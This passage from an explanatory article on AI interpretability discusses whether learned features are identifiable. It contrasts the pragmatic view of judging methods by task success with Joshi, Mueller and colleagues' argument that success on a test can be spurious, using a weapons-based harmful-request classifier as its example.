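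Something similar happened in the lamp scene, where the mixing function could absorb the arrow from the lamp to the sensor. Restricting the map to rotations rules out many of these false alignments, but the test may then miss a real correspondence if the network doesn't represent its variables linearly. A high accuracy is therefore informative only if the map is restricted. Comparing it with the accuracy for a random network or a wrong algorithm would show how much the map can achieve by itself.

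### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think interpretability can do without identifiable variables. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would be a step towards their ultimate goal, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. This approach avoids relying on explanation scores or reconstruction errors, which can be good even when a method has found nothing of interest. Its successes include steering vectors that can make models refuse requests, and concepts extracted from a chess program that have helped grandmasters improve.

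Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail elsewhere. Suppose the harmful requests in a test set all mention weapons and the harmless ones never do. A feature for weapons would detect harmful requests perfectly on that test, but it would miss a request for help with fraud. They cite evidence that classifiers built on SAE features can fail when the data change, and argue that identifiability theory could have predicted this, because the training data didn't determine which features should generalise.

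A pragmatist could fix the weapons example without any theorem, by adding requests about fraud to the test. The theory helps by specifying in advance which combinations the data must include, such as harmful requests that don't mention weapons and harmless ones that do. But its guarantees depend on assumptions, such as linear representation, that are hard to verify in a large model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that extensive testing under varied conditions partly addresses the problem, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict failures.

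The level of identifiability needed also depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that affine recovery is enough for a yes-or-no classifier, as it is for linear regression. Steering may need only block-wise recovery if related concepts share a subspace. Changing a single stored fact requires elementwise recovery, since editing a mixed feature could change other facts too. These are proposals for researchers to test.
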